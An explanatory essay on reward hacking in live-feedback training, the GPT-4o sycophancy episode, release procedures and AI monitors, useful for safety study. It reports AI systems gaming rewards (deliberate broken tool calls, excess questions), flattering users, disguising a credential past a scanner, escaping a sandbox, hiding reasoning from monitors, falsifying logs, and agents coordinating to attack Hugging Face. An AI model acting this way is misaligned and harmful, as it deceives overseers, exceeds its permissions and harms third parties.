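Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor's Composer model usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Cursor updates the model as often as every five hours. If a bug takes a week to surface, training may have produced more than 30 newer versions by then, so the reward mostly reflects what users notice within hours. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to take on longer tasks, with feedback that is less frequent but clearer because users will judge a finished result.

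Most users give no explicit feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's chatbot leave a "Love" reaction, a heart emoji, on about 0.1% of its messages. In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) asked users of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, for a rating each time the agent stopped work, and received one in about 5% of sessions.

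Missing ratings do harm mainly when the people who rate are not a random sample of all users. Suppose 800 of 1,000 users are satisfied. If 4% of the satisfied users and 10% of the dissatisfied ones leave a rating, the developer receives 32 good ratings and 20 bad ones, and satisfaction appears to be 62% instead of 80%. A comparison between two versions can still show which one satisfies more users if rating habits stay the same. But if a new version thanks people so warmly that 6% of satisfied users leave a rating, the developer receives 48 good ratings and 20 bad ones, and apparent satisfaction rises to 71% even though the number of satisfied users hasn't changed.

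Users also choose when to react. Han and colleagues found that people often react with a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. A reward model trained on these reactions gave farewells high scores. It sometimes gave valid refusals low scores, because users rarely react warmly to refusals.

The definition of a metric can introduce selection too. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. One of its metrics, engagement depth, is the average use among people who used the characters at all. If 500 people send 10 messages each, and a better model attracts another 100 who send 2 each, depth falls from 10 to 8.7, although nobody has sent fewer messages. Nie and colleagues also report engagement breadth, which reflects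 how regularly users engage and would normally rise in such a case.

Chen and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict the missing ratings from 15 features of a session, such as the tone of the user's messages, and combined the predictions with the real ratings using prediction-powered inference. They report confidence intervals nearly 40% narrower than those from ratings alone. However, the method requires the rated sessions to be a random sample, and they aren't, because users decided whether to rate. The gain is also surprisingly large. The best predictor had a correlation of only 0.29 with real ratings, which should narrow an interval by about 4%. A 40% reduction would require a correlation of about 0.8. One possible explanation is that the predictor was trained on some of the same ratings, which would make the intervals too narrow.

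### Checking an AI grader against users

Live user feedback can replace an AI grader as the source of the reward, or it can be used to check the grader. Developers can compare the grader's scores with users' reactions in individual sessions, or test whether the versions of the agent the grader prefers do better with users.

Chen and colleagues made the first comparison by giving three language models the full record of each session and having them predict the user's rating. The predictions' correlations with real ratings were between 0.14 and 0.23, lower than those of the simple statistical models. The language models may still have judged the code correctly, because users also respond to speed and tone, and some ratings reflect a bad mood. But with correlations this low, a developer shouldn't treat such a grader's score as a measure of user satisfaction.

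GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven coding benchmarks, but users were 7.8% less satisfied with it overall and preferred Claude on four of the seven matching kinds of task. The overall satisfaction result is more reliable than the results for each kind of task, some of which may be based on as few as 35 ratings.

A reward model's scores can match users' reactions much more closely when whole versions of a chatbot are compared. Han and colleagues used the reward model trained on Love reactions to score ten versions of Meta's chatbot on their answers to a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in Love reactions in live tests. But Meta had not optimised any of those ten versions directly for Love reactions. When the researchers did so, Love reactions increased but the answers got worse.

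| Weight of predicted Love reactions in the reward | Love reactions from real users | Helpfulness, scored by a reward model | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The researchers noticed the farewells when they read the replies. In one conversation, the most heavily optimised version repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both optimised versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The reward model had correctly predicted that users would leave more hearts, so the change would have passed a check based on hearts alone.

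Nie and colleagues found a case in which users disagreed with the AI grader. For most of the successful versions of their model, the reward model preferred the new version's replies to the old version's on 50–65% of users' prompts. This win rate was 70.7% for version 12, but in a live test, engagement depth fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed. A second win rate, based on conversations from internal testing, had dropped to 43.7%, which could have warned the team before release. The team now treats a large gap between the two win rates as a warning and keeps both below 65%. That limit is a rule of thumb, since it rests mainly on one failure among eight released versions.

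Their reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on data up to September 2024 correctly ranked 61% of the pairs in that month's batch of interactive chats but only 50% of October's, which is no better than guessing. A model retrained with the October data ranked 64% of October's pairs correctly. Trained annotators made these comparisons while chatting with the characters.

### Cursor's real-time training of Composer

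In 2026, Cursor described how it uses live feedback as a reward. In each cycle, the company collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version of Composer and converts the users' responses into rewards. It then updates the model, runs regression tests and releases the new version if it finds no significant decline. The cycle takes about five hours, which is fast enough to keep the feedback on-policy, or nearly so. Jackson and colleagues say that even on-policy feedback is noisy and requires large batches, and that older data would increase the risk of over-optimisation.

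The regression tests include CursorBench, which Cursor builds from its own engineers' coding sessions. These tests can catch a sudden drop in programming ability, but they are less likely to catch a slow decline if developers compare each version only with the previous one. A loss of 0.2 points per version is too small to notice, but with a new version every five hours, it adds up to almost 10 points in ten days. Comparing every new version with a fixed older one would reveal the decline.

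Cursor also ran an A/B test, assigning users or sessions to the old or the new version and comparing the results. For Composer 1.5, the agent's edits persisted 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses came 10.3% faster. Jackson and colleagues give no baselines or margins of error, but Cursor's traffic is so heavy that chance probably doesn't explain the results. A more serious problem is that the reward also comes from user responses, quite possibly the same ones. The A/B test would then show that training raised the measured reward among real users, which is weaker evidence that the code got better.

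Jackson and colleagues describe two cases of reward hacking. The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward.

Suppose a success earns +1, a failure earns −1, and Composer has a 30% chance of success on a hard task. An honest attempt then earns −0.4 on average. Under the original rule, a broken call earns nothing because it never enters the training data. Training makes failed attempts less probable and shifts that probability to other actions, including broken calls. The rule selectively removed failures, though it may have looked like ordinary data cleaning. Cursor fixed this by keeping broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also earns −1, an honest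 attempt has the higher average reward.

The second case was harder to notice because the behaviour is often desirable. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward function never made asking less attractive than editing, however many questions Composer asked. If a kept edit earns +1, a reverted one −1 and a question 0, asking earns more on average whenever the user is less than 50% likely to keep the edit, even if the request is clear.

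A developer watching only the share of edits that users keep would probably welcome this behaviour. Suppose users keep 95% of edits on 500 easy requests and 45% on 500 hard ones, or 70% overall. If the agent stops editing on the hard requests and its questions don't lead to any kept edits, the share rises to 95%, but the number of kept edits falls from 700 to 475. The developer could detect the problem by also tracking the total number of edits, which falls from 1,000 to 500. Cursor caught the behaviour through monitoring, and its post includes a chart of Composer's edit percentage over time. The company then changed the reward function, which stabilised the editing rate. It hasn't published the new function, but a small penalty for unnecessary questions would have a similar effect. With a penalty of 0.4, the agent in the example would edit whenever the chance of success was above 30%.

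### The GPT-4o sycophancy episode

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of OpenAI's two accounts, the company had focused too much on short-term feedback in the update and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

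The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes an update that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Two changes to a reward can be harmless individually but harmful in combination. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the honest answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If a second change shifts another 20% of the weight to a signal that scores the two answers as the ratings do, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. A team that tested each change separately would have approved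 both, because the honest answer scores higher under either change alone.

Before release, the combined model generally did well in offline evaluations, which include mathematics, coding and chat, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no release test for it. The company trusted the positive results over the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

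A larger A/B test wouldn't have helped, because it would only have made OpenAI more confident in releasing the new model. The test measured ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, and users may really have preferred the new model on all three.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. It monitored early use and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a few days of bad behaviour could reach a great many people.

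Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat behavioural problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, promised to give expert testing more weight, and planned an optional "alpha" phase in which users could try a model early. In its first account, OpenAI also said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight in feedback. This should help with advice that people come to regret, but Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals, such as whether users return, are much harder to predict from a model's responses.

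Giving testers more weight also has drawbacks. The newsletter Interconnects estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before a release, and notes that relying on qualitative judgements feels risky. Testers may also have felt uneasy about models that turned out to be fine. OpenAI would have to record such concerns for every release to find out how often they are justified.

### Is reward hacking harder to get away with?

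Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, because a model can exploit flaws anywhere in the system that collects and processes feedback, but they argue that it is also "harder for the model to get away with". In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users trying to finish their work are less forgiving. Each attempted hack becomes something like a bug report. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it leads to a better model by definition.

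That last statement is true but assumes the point in dispute. Users expose a hack only if they notice it and object to it, and their objection reaches somebody who can act on it. The broken tool calls didn't meet the last condition, because Cursor was discarding the evidence. Many GPT-4o users didn't object because they liked the answers, and their ratings probably reinforced the fault. Users were no less forgiving than the benchmark in this case, since the offline evaluations and the A/B test both favoured release.

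GPT-4o is not the only such case. Users in Han and colleagues' experiment gave 28% more hearts to a model with a lower helpfulness score. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations with Anthropic's Claude in which the assistant risked distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions. Users tended to rate these conversations favourably, at least in the short term. The ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better reply, so this doesn't prove that the harmful parts caused the favourable ratings. The finding is still a good reason not to use such ratings as a reward without another check.

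*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a system that recommends videos, argues much as Cursor does that feedback from users reflects their real preferences and so reduces the risk of reward hacking. In live tests, training on this feedback raised watch time by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% for training on a reward model. But the feedback took account of how long people watched, so the system was partly trained to increase watch time, and the result is weak evidence of whether viewers were glad to have watched.

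Cursor's description of simulation is also too pessimistic, because developers can monitor a model's behavior there as well as its score. Cursor used monitoring tools to catch Composer 2.5 hacking rewards in simulated tasks. For example, the model recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the team noticed during simulated training that the model had started leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, or using only the terminal, and added rewards to discourage such habits. Cursor also used monitoring to catch the excess of clarifying questions in live use.

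The claim still holds for faults that users notice quickly and dislike. An agent that fools an automatic test with broken code will have trouble satisfying a customer who needs to run that code. User feedback works better for programming than for companionship or personal advice, because users dislike a crash however pleasant the agent is. It works less well for security flaws that nobody discovers for a year.

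The best evidence for the claim comes from Meta, where the reward model strongly preferred version 12, but real users exposed the problem by using it less. Engagement was a check on the finished version, while the main reward came from annotators' preferences. Once a signal enters the reward, training selects for whatever raises it, so the signal becomes less useful as a check. Developers who train on live feedback could therefore reserve some signals, such as edits that survive for a month, for evaluation only.

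### Release procedures as measurements

Each common release procedure controls a different error, so one can't simply stand in for another.

| Procedure | Error it controls | Error it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A/B test | Differences in users, tasks or dates between versions | Users may prefer the worse version |
| Staged release | Widespread harm before anyone sees a fault | Faults that appear after the last stage |
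| Random human audit | Bias from who rates or complains | Rare faults, and faults the auditors miss |
| Rollback threshold | Slow or wishful decisions after release | Faults that no metric covers |

An A/B test assigns people at random, so a holiday or a change in customers affects both versions equally. Chance can still separate them if the test is small. To have about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ in a rate p, at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs roughly

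n = 16 · p(1 − p)/δ²

independent observations. If users keep 80% of edits, detecting a relative rise of 2.28% requires about 7,700 edits per version. Rare signals need far more. With Love reactions on 0.1% of messages, detecting a 28% increase requires about 200,000 messages per version, and a 9.7% increase requires 1.7 million. Han and colleagues calculated their results with one million, so their test had only a little better than an even chance of detecting the smaller effect.

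Han and colleagues assigned users at random but treated every prompt as a separate trial. Messages from the same user aren't independent, so this understates the uncertainty. If each user sent 20 prompts, and the reactions to prompts from the same user had a correlation of 0.05, the standard error would be √(1 + 19 · 0.05), or about 1.4, times as large. The 9.7% increase would then be 1.5 standard errors from zero instead of 2.1, though the 28% increase would still be clear. Tests can also miss slow effects. Those run by Nie and colleagues last seven days, usually with 10% of traffic on each version, which covers weekdays and weekends but not a reaction that takes a month to develop.

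Staged release gives the new version to a small share of users first and expands in steps. Suppose an agent handles a million sessions a day and a new fault ruins one in 10,000. A full release would ruin about 100 sessions on the first day. A release to 1% of users would ruin about one, with a 37% chance of ruining none. Each stage therefore has to be large enough for the fault to occur and long enough for somebody to report it. OpenAI completed the GPT-4o release in about a day, and the problem took roughly two more days to become clear. An optional alpha phase adds testing time, but its volunteers may be more enthusiastic or more tolerant than ordinary users.

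In a random audit, experts read a random sample of all sessions, including the great majority that nobody rated. This avoids the bias of ratings and complaints, and developers can use the results to correct totals from an AI grader. If the auditors find a fault in 10% of 300 sessions, the 95% margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points. A fault that occurs in 1% of sessions would appear at least once in 95% of such samples, though the auditors might not recognise it from one example. In 300 replies from Meta's most heavily optimised version, auditors would expect about eight to contain "bye", compared with two from the baseline.

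Flattery can sway auditors as much as anyone else. It helps to ask them specific questions, such as whether the assistant agreed with something false, and to hide the user's rating from them. Auditing only sessions with complaints finds faults faster but can't show how common those faults are.

A rollback threshold is a limit, set in advance, beyond which the developer restores an older version. It prevents a team from explaining away bad results after a launch. Heule and Katz describe similar alerts at Cursor, where the team treats unknown tool errors as bugs and receives an alert when their rate exceeds a fixed limit. For expected errors, such as a search that takes too long, the team uses a separate baseline for each tool and model, because some models make certain mistakes more often than others.

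Using many separate baselines also produces many false alarms. Suppose a tool normally fails on 2% of 10,000 calls an hour, and the alert goes off at 2.5%, about 3.6 standard errors above normal. Chance will trigger it less than once in 5,000 hours. But hourly checks on 50 tools for each of 10 models add up to 12,000 a day, which produce about two false alarms. That rate is tolerable if an alert only prompts someone to investigate, but too high if it automatically withdraws the model.

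The developer also needs a good version to return to. If a model changes every five hours and a bad habit has been growing for two weeks, about 67 versions may have it to some degree. The developer then has to restore an older version and correct the reward before training resumes, or the habit will probably come back.

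## AI monitors that watch agents at work

Complaints and rollbacks usually come after an agent has done something wrong. A monitor, usually another AI model, reads the agent's work while it is under way and flags unwanted behaviour. Unlike the detectors that search training logs for reward hacking, it looks for individual sessions that need attention. Its output prompts a person to review the session or a program to stop it, whereas a training grader's output is used to update the policy.

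One model could both monitor an agent and supply its reward, but using a monitor's verdicts as a reward changes what it can detect. Suppose cheating earns 1 point and honest work earns 0.3 on average, and developers subtract 1 point whenever the monitor finds a plan to cheat in the agent's written reasoning. Cheating with a written plan now earns 0, which is less than honest work, but cheating without one still earns 1. Training may make the agent honest, or it may only teach the agent to leave the plan out of its reasoning, and the alerts stop in either case.

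### What monitors read

The simplest monitors check one action at a time. They block forbidden commands and require the user's approval for sensitive ones. This takes little computation, and it can prevent an action instead of just reporting it. But an agent can do harm through steps that each look ordinary. On a coding task, reading a customer file, compressing a folder and uploading an archive are all normal actions, but together they may mean that private data has left the company.

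In July 2026, OpenAI described a case from its own use of a model trained for long tasks. The model was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a scanner blocked an attempt that contained a login credential, the model disguised the credential to get it past the scanner. A monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions can connect the disguise with the earlier block.

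Longer tasks also lead to more false alarms. If a check wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless actions, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one action in 39% of harmless 500-action sessions. A monitor that judges the whole sequence can use the rest of the session to dismiss many of these alarms.

Many monitors also read the agent's stated reasoning, or chain of thought, which can reveal the purpose of an action and sometimes a plan the agent has not yet carried out. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says this could be far more effective than reading actions and outputs alone, but that changes in training may make it less so.

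### Recall, precision, delay and coverage

A monitor's recall is the share of bad sessions it flags among those it reads, and its precision is the share of flagged sessions that are bad. Delay is the time between the unwanted action and the alert, and coverage is the share of all sessions the monitor reads. If bad sessions are equally common among the sessions it reads and those it doesn't, a monitor with 90% recall and 80% coverage catches 72% of all bad sessions.

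A monitor's precision falls when bad sessions are rare, as it does for detectors of reward hacking early in training. Suppose 100 of a million sessions are bad, and a monitor checks every session, has a recall of 90% and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. It flags 90 bad sessions and about 5,000 harmless ones, a precision of 1.8%. Reviewing every alert at ten minutes each would take about 850 hours. To reach 50% precision with the same recall, the monitor would have to reduce its false-alarm rate to 0.009%.

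Adding a second stage of review is usually easier than building such a precise monitor. Suppose a slower, more capable model examines every alert and confirms 95% of the true ones and 2% of the false ones.

| | Sessions flagged | Bad sessions among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 5,090 | 90 | 1.8% | 90% |
| After the second stage | 186 | 86 | 46% | 86% |

People now have 186 alerts to read instead of 5,090, but the second stage wrongly dismisses four or five bad sessions. It also can't recover the ten that the first stage missed, so it makes sense to set the first stage to flag more. If the first stage's recall rose to 97% and its false-alarm rate to 1%, the same second stage would leave about 292 alerts, 92 of them true.

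This arithmetic assumes that the second model's errors are independent of the first model's. Two similar models may both accept a bad agent's excuse for its behaviour, and the second stage would then dismiss more true alerts than expected from its average error rate.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a multi-stage monitoring system. Small classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use progressively more computation. The investigators review the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI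 estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it watches. It has not published the system's recall or false-alarm rate.

### Measuring recall when most failures are unknown

A monitor's precision is easy to measure because people can check its alerts, but its recall is harder to measure because nobody has a list of the bad sessions it missed.

One way to test a monitor is to plant known failures. If developers insert 200 bad sessions and the monitor flags 180, its recall on that kind of session is 90%, give or take about four percentage points. The result applies to real failures only if they resemble the planted ones, and people mostly plant failures they have already thought of. Planted failures also test whether anyone responds to the alerts.

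Random audits of unflagged sessions can find failures nobody anticipated, but they require very large samples. In the example, ten bad sessions remain among almost 995,000 unflagged ones, so a random sample of 1,000 has only a 1% chance of containing any. Even if auditors read 3,000 sessions and find no failures, up to 0.1% of the unflagged sessions could still be bad. That would be about 995 missed failures, and the monitor's recall could be as low as 8%. Reading the sessions that scored just below the monitor's threshold is more efficient, but it misses failures that scored very low.

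The third method uses incidents discovered in other ways, such as through customer reports. If customers reported 20 bad sessions and the monitor had flagged 18 of them, its estimated recall is again 90%, but with so few cases the true figure could easily be 70% or 97%. The estimate is also likely to be too high, because failures obvious enough for a customer to notice are probably easier for a monitor to detect.

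Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, used similar comparisons when they investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face. They had about 1,300 records of agents' sessions. To check how much of the relevant activity these covered, they drew 100 random messages from a separate store of the agents' communications and looked in the records for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their records had written well over 95% of the messages. One sweep by their AI classifiers found 96 records in which agents had falsified the output of a command, but it missed several cases that the investigators knew of.

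### Restoring access to a long-running agent

The model that disguised a credential had also been told to post its results only to Slack, an internal messaging service. Instead, it spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated computer in which it worked, and then posted the results publicly on GitHub. Earlier models had stopped at the same obstacle. OpenAI paused internal access to the model and trained it to retain instructions over longer sessions.

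A new monitor reads the model's sequence of actions as it develops and looks for signs that the model is getting around a user's restriction or a security boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. The user thus acts as a second reviewer, but may approve too quickly because they want the task finished.

To test the monitor, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and reran the model with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. One missed action was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop in its computing environment. The command timed out before running, so the low rating may partly reflect luck.

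The test was reasonable because it used real failures, but the safeguards had been designed with those failures in mind, and the model didn't always attempt the same misbehaviour the second time. OpenAI doesn't report the number of replays or the false-alarm rate, though it says that the first version was deliberately conservative and that it has since reduced unnecessary interruptions. After restoring limited access, the company observed no serious circumvention for several weeks. That is encouraging, but the company might not have observed a circumvention that the monitor missed.

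### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI published that account on July 20, 2026. The same day, its staff found evidence that other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had been taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must exploit a given flaw in a program and prove it by retrieving a hidden piece of text called a flag.

The agents in the test were supposed to have no direct access to the internet and no way to communicate with one another. But they could install software through an internal package service that had internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the service to reach the internet, and also used the service as a message board.

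Wijk and colleagues, two of them from METR and one from Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks they could not solve as instructed. They had found other ways to produce the flag but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents' efforts did not improve their scores.

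The assumption that the test was isolated also affected the other safeguards. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full abilities, so it ran the test without the protections that its customers' agents have. In a later experiment, the production system prompt and surrounding software could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The company already had monitors that read agents' reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, but it did not run them on this test, so they could not detect anything when the isolation failed.

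Other warnings did reach people before the attack was discovered.

| Date in 2026 | What staff or security tools noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents using a message board and reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know of its significance |
| June 27 | Agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
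| July 5 | Signs that agents had taken administrator control of the package service | OpenAI rebuilt the service, and cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 19 | Unusual use of the service's credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The June 27 alert was a true positive, and investigators correctly identified its source. Better recall would not have helped at that point, because the failure was the later decision to let the run continue. Staff probably found that decision easier because strange behaviour is normal in a cybersecurity test and they believed its consequences would stay inside the test.

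The case also shows a limit of reading sessions one at a time. One agent's note asking for a missing file looks trivial, but the danger becomes much clearer when hundreds of agents are answering such notes. A monitor has to compare sessions to detect this. OpenAI's planned rules for escalating alerts cover unauthorised coordination between agents or between separate runs.

OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because many agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One reasoned that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. But OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to help its monitoring techniques catch more of this type of behaviour, so the incident is not an independent test of them. The claim also leaves out how many false alarms the monitors would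 have raised on other tests. Speed is less of a concern. At one stage, the agents needed almost 13 hours to go from running code in one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator access across several, much longer than the hour that OpenAI's new rules allow for an alert and a response.

OpenAI now requires reasoning to be monitored whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or testing. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also describes teams of its strongest models that test their isolation by continuously trying to reach the internet, cross security boundaries or contact agents from which they should be separated. These tests are a clear improvement over assuming that isolation works, but they miss any weakness that the testing models cannot find, and the next model may be able to find it.

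### When stated reasoning becomes less informative

The monitors in OpenAI's claim depend on agents writing down what they intend. Monitorability is the degree to which an observer can identify properties of a model's behaviour, such as whether it will cause harm, from what the model reveals. Rewarding or penalising the reasoning itself could reduce monitorability, as in the example of the agent that learns to leave out its plan. OpenAI therefore tries to keep the reasoning hidden from the automated graders used in training, which score only the agent's actions and answers.

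The Hugging Face records contain some indirect evidence that this helps. Agents worked hard to falsify the record of their actions but showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full record could have read that too. Wijk and colleagues suggest that training may have taught the agents not to worry about graders reading their reasoning, but acknowledge other explanations, such as what the agents had read about the test.

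The separation is easy to break by mistake. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses OpenAI's disclosure that graders could see recent models' reasoning during some of their training. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not damaged monitorability, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis.

Monitorability can also decline when models gain more control over their reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated the models' lack of control as reassuring, because a model that can't control its reasoning will struggle to hide anything in it. Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating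 information in it. The model card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial".

*External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, published by The Straits Times, reports that tests by OpenAI and an outside review found that agents could sometimes evade monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its live safeguards. It stresses that its findings about the model Astra come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade the monitors. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, so the risk may mostly concern tasks that Astra can do with little written reasoning. For harder tasks, Astra would still have to write out its steps where a monitor can read them.

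A developer wouldn't notice such a decline from the number of alerts. In the earlier example of a million sessions, a fall in recall from 90% to 60% reduces first-stage alerts only from 5,090 to 5,060. Even a drop in confirmed alerts could mean either less misbehaviour or lower recall. In a simulation of internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. Suppose Sol misbehaved in 100 sessions and the monitor flagged 80 of them. If it flagged 40 of Astra's sessions, Astra could have misbehaved in 50 sessions with recall still at 80%, or in 100 with recall down to 40%. OpenAI's other tests also found Astra better behaved, so at least part of the improvement is probably real, but a developer can't tell how much from the flags.

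Developers have to measure monitorability separately for each new model. The Astra system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports tests in which researchers did nothing to change the signals the model gives to monitors, and tests in which they gave it an incentive to evade the monitors. OpenAI has published part of its test collection so that other developers can report comparable results.

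Models will probably keep getting harder to monitor through their reasoning. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied two indirect measures: how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning, and how well it can control the reasoning it does write. Models that had learned to predict text better in their initial training were also better at solving problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over written reasoning. The researchers call both measures imperfect but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor this way.

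thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that an outside team from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI assessing, among other claims, whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert the company's safeguards. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from the published results, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.
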